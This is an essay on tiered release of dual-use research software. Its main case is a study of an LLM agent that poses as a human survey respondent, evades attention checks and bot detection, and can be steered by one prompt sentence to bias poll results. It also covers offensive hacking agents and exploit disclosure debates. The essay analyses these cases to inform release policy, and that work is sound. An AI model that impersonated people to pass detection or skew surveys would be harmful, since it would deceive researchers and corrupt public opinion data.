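# Tiered release of dual-use research software: withholding working code and sharing parts of it with vetted researchers

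## Research software that can be misused, and the ways to release it

Dual-use research software is code written for research that others could use to do harm, here mainly to commit fraud or avoid detection. Much of it comes from work on defences. Security researchers, for example, build AI agents that break into computer networks, because a successful break-in on a test network shows the owners of real networks that their defences would fail. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), whose 2026 version audits 54 papers on such agents, describes them as "deployable, re-pointable", meaning that anyone who obtains one can aim it at a network whose owner never agreed to a test. Attackers would also have more interest in a tool that shows more convincingly that a defence fails.

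So the researcher has to decide what to publish. One option is tiered release, which divides a work's materials by how dangerous they are and gives each part to a different audience, from the general public to a few approved people.

The worry about dual use is older than this kind of software. The US National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces it from Cold War controls on physics and engineering to the biology of the early 2000s, when a US advisory board coined the term "dual use research of concern". The board meant research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Security researchers have since borrowed the idea, though the analogy with biology is limited. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*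 (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) suggests that the most dangerous hacking agents may need oversight similar to laboratory biosafety levels.

### How software differs from an idea or a sample

In 2001, researchers in Australia published an account of a mousepox strain that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics saw it as a guide for terrorists, but anyone following it would still have needed a laboratory, materials and trained people. Physical virus samples are limited in a different way, because they are kept in a freezer where a custodian can count, guard or destroy them.

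People can read code as text, but they can also run it without understanding it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, puts this combination at the centre of the release problem. Kollanyi (2016), in *Where Do Bots Come From?*, described an early example on Twitter, where code shared on the website GitHub let people set up and deploy automated accounts quickly. Happe and colleagues say AI agents have lowered the required skill further, and cite a case in which someone used an open-source agent to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

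Happe and colleagues note that equipping a biological laboratory is expensive, which keeps many would-be abusers out, while AI tools cost very little to spread and run. Software also crosses borders more easily than laboratory work does, so someone stopped by one country's rules can set up in another.

An author who shares code cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop behind the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). This matters more because the hazard can grow after publication. An agent built on a language model becomes more capable when somebody plugs in a better model. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers and found only two that acknowledged that future models would make their own tools easier to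 abuse.

Authors seldom plan for taking a release down. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen published collections of prompts that ask AI models for malicious code, and found no takedown policy or removal contact in any of them. A takedown would only stop new downloads, and the copies already on other people's machines would remain.

A tool's developer could also build in safeguards, such as making it run only in a closed test environment or refuse to target public websites. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a review of tools that write attacks automatically, considers both measures and notes that anyone with the source code can remove them. Preventing misuse of software that people can download and edit therefore depends mostly on deciding what to release.

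### The parts of a software project

Researchers can make that decision separately for each part of a project. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed AI models a false dichotomy, since the risks and benefits depend on which components the developer makes public. The same is true of a research tool. A typical project has six parts, which differ a good deal in how useful they are to each kind of reader.

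| Part | What an honest reader gains | What a dishonest reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The claim, the method and the evidence; a warning to defenders | Knowledge that the attack works and roughly what sort of approach succeeds |
| Prompts (written instructions to a language model) | A way to see what the model was asked to do, and to reuse the wording in new tests | Tested instructions, which can be a large share of the tool when the model does most of the work |
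| Data | A chance to recheck the numbers and look for traces that give the tool away | Usually little, unless the records contain harmful material or show which defences failed |
| Analysis code | A way to redo the statistics and find mistakes | Almost nothing |
| Code that generates results | A way to rerun the experiment, vary it and try other models | The tool's core ability, without a connection to a real target |
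| Code that acts on live systems | A realistic test for defences, and evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory | The step from demonstration to use |

Production code is a complete version of a tool that can act on real systems without further engineering. Some authors publish part of their code but withhold the part that would complete the tool. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) published the code that writes his survey-answering agent's responses but withheld the scripts that submit them.

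The boundaries in the table are less clear than they look, especially for prompts. Prompts read like documentation, and authors often print them in an appendix without much thought, but they may contain much of the know-how in an agent built around a language model. Happe and Cito therefore count a paper that prints its offensive prompts as having released something attackers could use, even if its authors withheld the code.

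### The ladder of release

For each part, the author can choose among roughly seven levels of access.

1. Nothing. The author keeps the work private, sometimes including the fact that it exists. Clear cases are hard to cite for obvious reasons, and journals rarely force the choice. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that reviews risky papers; it has asked for changes but, as the National Academies workshop heard, no paper has met with rejection on safety or security grounds.
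2. Description only. In 2013 researchers in California announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic information, because no antidote was known. Existing antitoxins later turned out to work against it.
3. Template. This is a partial version that shows the tool's structure but lacks the parts that make it work against real targets. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to defences, has one in preparation. In it the harmful layer is "structurally absent rather than switched off", so no change of settings can restore it.
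4. Code on request. The author gives the material to people who ask and who appear to be genuine researchers. Under the release plan in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), the code becomes public while the prompts, which are the sensitive part in this case, go only to researchers who request them for defensive work.
5. Code under a signed agreement. The recipient signs a research-purpose agreement, a document that states what the material may be used for and forbids passing it on. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which presents a tool for testing how AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, comes close to this: its most sensitive tier sits behind a signed attestation, and its licence prohibits harmful use.
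6. Use through a hosted service. The software stays on the owner's server, and users send it requests without ever holding a copy. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 language models this way, to approved users.
7. Full publication. Everyone gets everything. In Happe and Cito's audit, 21 of the 54 papers on hacking agents came with public source code.

The ladder is ordered roughly by how many people can use the software, from fewest to most, not by how much of it each user receives. A hosted service can serve thousands of people without giving any of them a copy, whereas a signed agreement gives a few people a complete copy. Shevlane prefers hosting because it lets the owner monitor use, block people who break the rules and withdraw an ability that proves harmful. He is writing about AI models, however. A hosted version of a tool that acts on live systems would carry out the attack for the user, so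 its owner would also have to control which systems it could target.

Users can sometimes replace the code that a template leaves out. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane concludes that authors cannot limit a tool to good uses by leaving parts out, because people receive either too little to run it or enough to use it however they like. That seems too strong as a general rule, since some missing parts are much harder to replace than a standard text generator. But anyone assessing a template should ask how much work it would take to rebuild what the author left out.

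Levels four to six are forms of managed access, in which a custodian decides who may use the material and on what terms. They depend on vetted researchers, whose identity, affiliation and purpose the custodian has checked. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers such controls unreliable for anything people can download, because researchers share files and passwords within their own circles, but still useful as a barrier. Some products are also hard to release in parts. Brase told the National Academies workshop that a person either has access to a biological design system, for instance, or does not.

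Researchers who build hacking agents rarely choose an option between full release and complete withholding. Besides the 21 papers with public code, Happe and Cito found six that printed offensive prompts without the full code, and four whose authors said they were withholding or gating the code for security reasons. The other 23 papers, or 43%, gave no information about availability. The missing information is not evidence of caution, because the researchers may have had commercial reasons or untidy code, or may never have considered the question.

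### Tiered release, staged release and coordinated disclosure

Writers on this subject often conflate tiered and staged access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), for example, puts "tiered or staged access" under a single heading and describes a gradual opening to everybody. The terms are worth separating because tiered access is about who can get the software, while staged access is about when.

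Tiered release limits who gets the material, while staged release limits when people get it. The standard example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019 while it and outside partners studied possible harms. A staged release ends with everyone having everything, so the delay is useful only if people make use of it. A leak can also cut the delay short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and according to Solaiman, the model itself leaked twelve days later.

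A tiered release needs no end date, so production code can stay with a few approved people indefinitely. An author can also open a restricted tier once the danger has passed. The discovery that existing antitoxins worked against the new botulinum strain is the kind of news that would justify doing so.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells those who can repair a weakness, then informs the public after the repair or a deadline. Full disclosure means publishing the weakness and the means of exploiting it to everyone at once. Happe and colleagues write that many security practitioners have favoured full disclosure because it forces defenders to act, while software vendors and emergency response teams prefer coordination.

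Coordinated disclosure deals with a vulnerability but doesn't settle what to do with the tool. Often there is no new vulnerability to report. Of the 54 papers on hacking agents, one found a new vulnerability, which its authors reported to the vendor. The rest mostly automated known techniques, so there was no vendor to warn, but their authors still had to decide whether to publish the agent. When someone should be notified, coordinated disclosure is easy to combine with tiered release. The plan in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* gives the maintainers of the four collections it draws on fourteen days to review the material before anyone else gets access.

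### Reproduction and replication

The usual objection to withholding code is that nobody can then check the results. Whether that is true depends on the kind of check. Reproduction means obtaining the reported results again from the original code and data, while replication means testing the same claim with newly built tools or newly gathered data.

Everyday usage confuses replication with reproduction. The journal Political Analysis (2025) asks authors for a "replication package" containing instructions, scripts, a master script that runs them all, and the data, but these are materials for reproduction. They let a reader confirm that the published numbers follow from the published files. This check catches coding errors and some kinds of fraud, but a tool that works only under its author's laboratory conditions would also pass.

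Withholding part of a project prevents reproduction only if the missing part helped to produce the numbers, and Westwood maintains that his submission scripts did not. Replication can go ahead without the original code if the paper describes the tool well enough. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested the wider claim about survey-answering agents this way in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, using newly built agents, an expanded version of Westwood's published prompt and fresh data from seven survey platforms.

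Critics such as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) still object in *Reply to Westwood* that outsiders cannot validate or stress-test Westwood's central claims without the code. They have a point, particularly when another team builds its own agent and it fails. The team cannot easily tell whether the original claim was wrong or its own agent was worse, and running the original agent would be the most direct way to find out.

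## The survey-answering agent whose submission scripts were withheld

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built the agent behind that dispute to test an assumption that online survey research depends on, that a coherent set of answers comes from a person. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the study in November 2025. The study won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize in the behavioural and social sciences, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). The experiment also produced a working fraud tool, which Westwood divided before release. Whether he divided it in a sensible place depends on what each half does and which half produced the results.

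### Why online surveys are exposed

Researchers in public health, psychology, economics and political science rely on surveys, and many now recruit respondents through websites that pay small sums for completed questionnaires. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk have enabled a revolution in behavioural research by giving fast access to large and varied groups. The platforms also promise that respondents are real people, whom Prolific's advertising calls "100% human".

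Nobody watches the respondents, so researchers put tests into the questionnaire. A typical test is the attention check, a question that anyone who reads it properly will get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Researchers designed most of these checks to catch bored people and crude bots.

Cheating was common before anyone built a capable agent. Westwood cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data-quality company, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, whatever the cause. He also cites a 2024 sample of Prolific users in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, which suggests that many used AI but doesn't prove that any particular participant did.

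Someone who asks a chatbot for help still has to go through the survey themselves, which limits how many surveys one person can spoil. An agent that completes the whole survey removes that limit.

### How the agent works and how Westwood tested it

Westwood calls his agent an "autonomous synthetic respondent", meaning a program that completes a survey while posing as a human participant. It has two layers. The outer layer extracts the questions and answer options from the web page, converts images and recordings into text, and enters the answers in a way that resembles a person using a keyboard and mouse. The inner layer is a language model that chooses the answers.

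Before each survey, the program assigns the model a persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party. It draws these at random, using weights based on US census estimates. It also supplies the persona's earlier answers with each new question, so that someone who reported two children on page one doesn't report having none on page four.

The agent uses a single prompt of about 500 words for every survey, with no advice on particular questions. Westwood refined the prompt on free-text questions and on questions meant to expose superhuman abilities, then left it unchanged for everything else. The attention checks were new to the agent, so its score on them is a fair test. Its score on the superhuman-ability questions is weaker evidence because it comes partly from material he had used for tuning.

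He repeated each core experiment 300 times, with a new persona each time. The study comprises 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini, and he ran a subset of tasks on nine models to see whether the behaviour was limited to one company's models.

The outer layer is slow because it imitates a person's pace. To save time, Westwood left it out when he collected the data for the 300 personas and had the inner layer produce the answers directly. He documented the full process separately in a worked example, with screenshots of the agent filling in a survey on Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform, and the records that Qualtrics saved. Nearly all the study's numbers therefore describe the agent's answers, while the evidence that it can operate a survey page comes from the worked example.

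### What the agent achieved

The best-known result is that the agent passed attention checks 99.8% of the time. Westwood took 20 checks from the academic literature, including some from a paper on detecting AI responses, and put each to the agent 300 times. It made 10 errors in those 6,000 trials and never failed 18 of the 20 questions. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon. When he gave it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, it declined 97.7% of the time.

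The answers were also consistent with the personas. Personas without a high-school diploma named 30.0% of US state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees. Average monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Personas over 65 typically reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, presumably because the children had grown up.

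The agent did less well on a psychological scale measuring appetite for social disorder. The model never endorsed two of the items, probably because its safety training discouraged doing so, and the scale's internal consistency fell below the usual threshold. Westwood found that a small edit to the prompt fixed the problem, but he kept the original result to avoid tuning the agent to the test.

He then tried to bias the answers. Asked to name America's main military rival, the agent named China in 86.3% of trials. Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced that to 11.7%. A partisan instruction raised the Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38.3% to 97.3%, and the opposite instruction cut it to 1%. The personas' stated party membership barely changed in either case, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would not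 have noticed the bias.

A real attacker could change a poll's result with a small number of such respondents. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Pushing the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

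In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point amounts to 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the trailing candidate would reverse it. The numbers are low because the election was close, and 17 people who lied would have had the same effect. With an agent, one operator could supply all 17 responses cheaply and do it again for the next poll. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls of 1,500 people each and found that fewer than 30 biased responses in each of five polls could make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie.

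The agent could also distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood used it to rerun a study that tests whether people are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on a non-democracy. The agent correctly guessed the direction of the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers favored the hypothesis. Its personas supported a strike on a non-democracy 57% of the time and on a democracy 23% of the time. In an earlier replication with human respondents, the figures were 50% and 41%. A few of these personas in a real sample would make the effect look bigger than it is, and a researcher who expected the effect would have little reason to be suspicious.

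Westwood estimates that completing a typical survey with a commercial model costs about $0.05, so nearly all of a $1.50 payment would be profit. That estimate covers running the agent but not building it. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) point out that his version took engineering effort, which the ready-made agents they tested largely don't require.

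### The limits Westwood states

The study's biggest gap is that Westwood did not give the same questionnaire to a large comparison group of people. He claims only that his agent's answers are plausible enough to pass existing filters, not that they match the distributions a human population would produce.

Without human figures, it is hard to tell whether a 99.8% pass rate makes the agent blend in or stand out, since real people get distracted and fail attention checks. Westwood himself lists unnaturally perfect consistency and superhuman general knowledge among the signs that might give an agent away. Zhang and colleagues later tested 211 people in person and found that some of the AI-detection tests they tried flagged more than 16% of them, so a test that looks strict can still be poor at distinguishing machines from people.

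The election figures assume that an attacker can create accounts with a survey company and that the company then selects those accounts for the poll, as Westwood notes. Surveys open to almost anyone who clicks a link are most at risk, while those that recruit people by postal address are probably immune. He does not claim that AI agents already dominate online panels, and he thinks current detection methods cannot count them exactly.

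He also regards the agent as a minimal proof of concept. The costs and models reflect the time of the study, and a government or a well-funded company could build something harder to detect. He avoided black-market services that a criminal might use to pass human-verification tests. He considers the results a lower bound on the threat. That is reasonable for the quality of the answers, but less clearly so for the agent as a whole, because he does not report how often it completed real surveys undetected.

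### The availability statement, part by part

The manuscript dated 16 October 2025 ends with a data-availability statement that divides the project into a public part and a withheld part. Westwood posted the public part, "all code necessary to replicate the analyses and generate survey responses", on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers deposit their materials. The supplement contains the full prompt. Anyone can therefore obtain the response-generating code and its prompt without asking.

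Westwood withheld the scripts that submit the finished answers to Qualtrics, citing research ethics and the prevention of misuse. He argues that the scripts only simulate human data entry and are not needed to reproduce the study's analytical findings. Because the study shows how such automation could undermine online research, he calls withholding them "the responsible course of action".

It is a little unclear exactly which code is withheld. The outer layer both reads survey pages and fills them in, but the statement covers only the code for the final submission and does not specify whether the page-reading code is public. The statement also lists code but not the stored responses, which matters to anyone who wants to recount the 10 errors without generating 6,000 new answers.

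For the rest, readers are told to "contact the author for information about accessing the code". Westwood sets no conditions on who may apply or what they may do with the scripts, and he mentions no signed research-purpose agreement. He also does not say how he would check an applicant's identity or whether anyone else would take part in the decision. On the ladder of release, this is roughly code on request, and perhaps a little less, since he offers only information about access.

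The manuscript does not mention a template either. The public code can partly serve as one, but Westwood presents it as material for reproducing his results, not as a reduced version of the tool for other researchers to build on.

He set out these terms about a month before publication, so a researcher who wants the scripts should rely on the journal's final version. The restriction itself seems to have stayed in place after publication. *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an opinion piece in the market-research publication Research Live, says he has not shared the full code, and Rothschild and colleagues made their complaint about validation after the paper came out.

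### Which claims the public code can reproduce

As Westwood argues, most of his statistics do not depend on the submission scripts, but some of the study's other claims do.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Is the public code enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attention-check trials | Answers generated without the page-filling layer | Yes, though a rerun with new personas may give a slightly different count |
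| Its answers fit the assigned persona | The same kind of data | Yes |
| One added sentence can bias its answers | The same kind of data, with an altered prompt | Yes |
| It exaggerates an experimental effect | The same kind of data, set against published human results | Yes |
| Between 10 and 52 responses could flip a poll | A calculation from published polls | Yes, and the calculation needs no agent |
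| A survey costs about $0.05 to complete | An estimate of running costs | In part: a user can price the answers, but reading the page may cost extra |
| It handles audio and video questions | Worked examples in the supplement | Only if the public code includes the part that converts recordings to text |
| It can complete a Qualtrics survey from start to finish | A worked example with screenshots and saved records | No |
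| Its typing and mouse use pass for human | A description of the design and the worked example | No |

A "yes" in the table means that an outsider could run the code and expect similar but not identical numbers, because language models give varying answers to the same question. A company can also change or retire a commercial model at any time, so someone who reruns the experiment years later may have to use a different model, which would be closer to a replication than a reproduction.

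The last two rows concern the claim that alarmed people. To get paid, a fraudster has to complete the survey, which means getting a real page to accept the answers without triggering any background monitoring. Westwood offers an example and an observation as evidence that the agent can do this. He writes that the agent entered data on Qualtrics pages that displayed a badge for reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service.

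The observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. One version of reCAPTCHA gives each visitor a score and lets the survey's owner decide what to do about low scores. Rilla and colleagues used the Qualtrics form of reCAPTCHA this way, and 2.7% of their participants scored below the threshold they chose. An agent could enter data on such a page and still receive a score that exposed it afterwards. To find out whether this happened, a researcher would need the score from each run, or the scripts to produce new runs.

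Readers have tended to merge the two kinds of claim. The news site 404 Media headlined its article *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, as if the matter were settled. A more sober review, *Public opinion trends in American society*, describes the study as showing that a fairly basic bot passes nearly all commonly used online survey filters. The evidence supports this well for filters that judge the content of an answer, but the manuscript reports no pass rate for filters that judge how someone types, moves a mouse or connects to the site.

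The end-to-end claim may still be true. Software that fills in web forms is ordinary technology, and the screenshots and Qualtrics records are evidence that the agent worked at least once. Another team could write its own submission script and test it on its own survey without contaminating anyone's data. If the test failed, though, the fault might lie in the new script rather than the original claim, as with any rebuilt agent.

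Without releasing more of the tool, he could have narrowed the gap by running the complete agent through, say, a hundred surveys on his own Qualtrics account and publishing the completion rate and bot-detection scores. Outsiders would still have had to trust his figures, but they currently have none for the part of the tool they cannot run.

### How other survey studies released their agents

*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, by Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University, describes an agent they built to read and complete web surveys. The team put "all agent and survey files" on GitHub with setup instructions, so the release includes the code that fills in survey pages, the kind of component Westwood withheld.

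Panda and colleagues tested the agent on a survey they had built. They ran it 200 times with each of three small, freely available language models, and the 600 runs took about three hours on a single computer. Most runs ended in a complete submission, and in all of these the agent passed the attention checks on both question pages. The team then removed descriptive wording from the hidden code behind the survey's images. Accuracy on the image questions dropped substantially, and performance on the visual attention check moved towards chance, because the models had been using the descriptions instead of the images themselves.

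Because both the agent and the survey are public, anyone can repeat the entire experiment without using a commercial panel. A survey designer can also add a new defence and test whether the agent still gets through. Westwood's release doesn't allow either.

The drawback is that strangers have the whole tool. It is probably less dangerous than his, since Panda and colleagues built it for one test survey and do not describe any attempt to imitate human typing or timing. Someone with programming experience could still adapt it, a possibility the paper does not discuss. Its impact statement acknowledges many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That wording is standard in machine-learning papers, but it fits poorly here because researchers are trying to keep survey-taking programs out of their surveys.

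Two other studies of survey-taking agents contain no explicit position on releasing code. Rilla and colleagues assembled their 2026 agents from existing products, so they had little software of their own to withhold. They published the full prompt instructing the agents to stay in character, and their preprint has no availability statement.

Independent experts built agents specifically for Zhang and colleagues' study, including one that the tests never caught. The paper's availability statement covers the anonymised survey data and the study materials but does not mention the agents' code. Readers cannot tell whether the team is deliberately withholding that code, would share it on request, or didn't consider it part of the data, and the difference matters a good deal for the agent that escaped detection.

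| Study | Prompt | Code that generates answers | Code that fills in pages | Stated reason for any restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood | Public | Public | Withheld; contact the author | Research ethics and preventing misuse |
| Panda and colleagues | Public, with the agent's files | Public | Public | No restriction |
| Rilla and colleagues (2026) | Public | Existing products | Existing products | None given |
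| Zhang and colleagues | Not specified in the statement | Not specified in the statement | Not specified in the statement | None given |

Of the four survey studies, only Westwood's explains what he held back and why. None combines withheld production code with a template made for sharing or describes a procedure for vetting researchers who ask for more. The malware study *Whetstones*, which has a template in preparation, comes closer to that arrangement.

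## The case for publishing everything

Panda and colleagues published their whole survey agent without explaining why they thought they should. People in open science and computer security have argued for full publication for decades, and they make four main arguments. Each rests on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

### Results that nobody can rerun

Scientists who work with computers make this argument about research code in general:

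1. A computed result has not earned belief until other people can check it by running it again.
2. They cannot run it again without the code.
3. So a researcher who withholds the code has not earned belief.

*WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (Buckheit and Donoho, 1995) is a classic statement of the case for publishing everything. Buckheit and Donoho worked at Stanford on wavelets, a mathematical tool for analysing signals and images, and released all the code behind their published figures. Following the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, they described an article on computational science as "merely advertising of the scholarship" and said the scholarship itself was the software and the instructions that produced the figures. They compared publishing results without these to announcing a theorem without its proof.

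Their reasons were mostly practical. In one of their stories, a student tells a professor that an idea doesn't work. Without the student's own software, the professor can't tell whether the fault lies in the idea, the program, the settings or the way the student displayed the results. Anyone who rebuilds a survey-answering agent from a description and sees it fail has much the same problem. In another story, an author leaves the settings out of a paper because he has forgotten which ones produced the published picture.

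Unreleased code can hide problems more serious than lost settings. Scientific American's *Secret Computer Code Threatens Science* (2012) links it to a Duke University case that ended in retractions, resignations and cancelled clinical trials for lung and breast cancer. Morin and six colleagues (2012) complained in the journal *Science* that withholding source code turns programs into "black boxes". Biologists raised a similar objection in 2024, when Google DeepMind published its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 without the code.

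This is a strong argument for releasing the code that produced the results, but that code is sometimes only part of the tool. Buckheit and Donoho's rule covers the software that generates the figures. By that standard, Westwood had to publish his answer-generating code, which he did. He had to publish the submission scripts only to support the claim that his agent can complete a real survey.

Buckheit and Donoho's wavelet software was harmless, so the main drawback of publishing it was the effort of preparing it for other people. Developers of a dangerous tool could instead let a few independent researchers run it. Everyone else would then have to trust those researchers, whereas the argument for publishing everything is that readers should be able to check the results themselves.

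### Testing defences against the real attack

The second argument comes from people who protect computer systems:

1. Defenders find out whether a defence works by attacking it.
2. A description or a weakened copy may lack whatever makes the real attack succeed.
3. Nobody can list in advance everyone who has something to defend.
4. So researchers should make the real attack public.

The best evidence for publishing everything is Metasploit, a free toolkit of working attacks on software. HD Moore started it in 2003 while working in penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it. His team relied on a large collection of other people's exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that typical public exploits were useless for professional work because they were poorly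 documented and hard to adapt to a new target.

He designed a common framework for them. The first version had 11 exploits, and most people either ignored it or told him to drop it. In Rapid7's *Discovering a new path in asset discovery* (2019), he remembers that people didn't think the tool was safe, and in many cases didn't think it should be legal to use.

Rapid7, a security company, bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept the code open. By May 2010 it had more than 550 exploits, HD Moore said in Threatpost's *Q&A*. Network administrators used it to justify installing patches, software developers to check that their own patches worked, and security analysts to run penetration tests, according to an interview in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine. Moore told Roberts in *The mind of HD Moore* (2006) that a company that has hired consultants to look for flaws can run the exploits to check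 whether the reported flaws are real.

Metasploit's rule for adding exploits was narrower than "publish everything". Moore told Threatpost that a vulnerability qualified if attackers were already using it, or if the details or a patch were already public. He included unpatched flaws because users still needed to test their defences against them. The rule does not cover a new attack known only to the researcher who built it.

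Metasploit also saves attackers time. In *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, Securosis sees good reasons for full disclosure but admits that it "helps script kiddies break into grandma's computer". Script kiddies are people who run attacks they couldn't have written. Securosis says that with tools like Metasploit, exploits appeared within hours or days of a flaw's disclosure instead of months.

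Researchers could avoid some of this by giving the code to defenders privately. Moore rejected that idea in 2006. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, had let some customers buy information early, and someone used it to make an exploit. "Partial disclosure never works," he told Roberts. One leak is weak evidence that it never works, and publishing guarantees attackers access that they would get only occasionally through leaks.

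He also complains that private sharing means catering to groups somebody has deemed trustworthy, and this objection is harder to answer. The large survey platforms are easy to identify and contact, but the many researchers who write their own questionnaires are not. Because Panda and colleagues released their survey agent, any of those researchers can test a survey with it.

### Making vendors repair their products

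A third argument is about incentives:

1. A software flaw harms users much more than it harms the vendor, so the vendor has little reason to pay for a repair.
2. Vendors ignore private reports and dismiss public ones that lack details.
3. A published exploit makes ignoring the flaw embarrassing and expensive.
4. So researchers should publish exploits.

Security researchers posted software flaws, often with code to exploit them, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993, and Full Disclosure, which followed in 2002. Software companies objected. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and asked researchers to stop arming hackers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier replied that November in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001).

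Schneier set out the argument more fully in 2007, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He says researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports or even threatened legal action. Researchers then announced flaws without the details, and companies called them "theoretical" until a hacker wrote an exploit, then quickly issued a patch. According to him, companies began repairing flaws routinely only once researchers published everything.

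Schneier accepts coordinated disclosure, but thinks it works only because researchers can threaten to publish. A year earlier, *"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) had criticised him for overlooking the importance of that threat. His position is a significant concession, because if vendors act because of the threat, researchers need to publish exploits only often enough to keep it believable.

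One episode from that debate resembles Westwood's release. At a security conference in 2006, two researchers showed a video of an attack on an Apple laptop without giving full details. In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) called this practice "disclosing a vulnerability without really disclosing it". The same complaint could be made about Westwood's screenshots of his agent completing a Qualtrics survey, although he published much more alongside them.

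The incentive argument is weaker for surveys than for software because it requires someone who can fix the problem. A software company can patch its own program, but surveys rely on the assumption that coherent answers come from a person, and no company can fix that. Each survey platform can gradually improve detection among its own participants, but a published agent continues to work on platforms that haven't done so.

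Westwood's case also suggests that researchers can attract attention without releasing production code. His study made headlines and prompted follow-up tests even though he kept his submission scripts private. It is less clear whether the platforms have fixed much as a result.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Publishing an exploit can be risky even when a patch exists, because many users won't have installed the patch. This was the problem in March 2021, when GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, removed an exploit for Microsoft's own software.

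On 2 March, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The following week an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that combined two of them. GitHub took it down within hours. By then hackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice's *Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

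Jang said he wanted to give people a last chance to patch, that his code needed some changes before it would work, and that he didn't mind GitHub removing it. Others objected to the removal. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that exploit code can be the incentive organisations need to install a patch. Other analysts replied that some small organisations can't patch quickly, whatever their incentives. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary wanted researchers to study the exploit and publish defensive advice instead of the code.

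Some researchers also accused GitHub of a double standard, since it had left up exploits for other companies' patched products. Malwarebytes reported the accusation in *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) but expressed some sympathy for Microsoft, because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

GitHub then revised its rules. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), it separated actively harmful content from "at-rest code" that supports security research. The final rules, published about five weeks later, explicitly permitted dual-use security research. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub added that it would assume good intentions and let users appeal.

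In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable called a draft of the revisions a good start but wanted GitHub to stop restricting dual-use content altogether. Tenable worried that restrictions during a widespread attack would keep information from defenders when they most needed it.

GitHub's policy in force in July 2026, *Active Malware or Exploits*, still welcomes dual-use research and forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may still restrict dual-use code that attackers are distributing through the site. It usually puts the code behind a login, temporarily where feasible, and removes code only as a last resort.

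GitHub would probably find the 2021 removal harder to justify under these rules. At the time, it said that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but it didn't say they were getting Jang's code from GitHub. However, Jang had posted the code as a gist, a format for sharing short pieces of code. GitHub can't put gists behind a login, and the policy gives them as an example of content it may have to remove for that reason.

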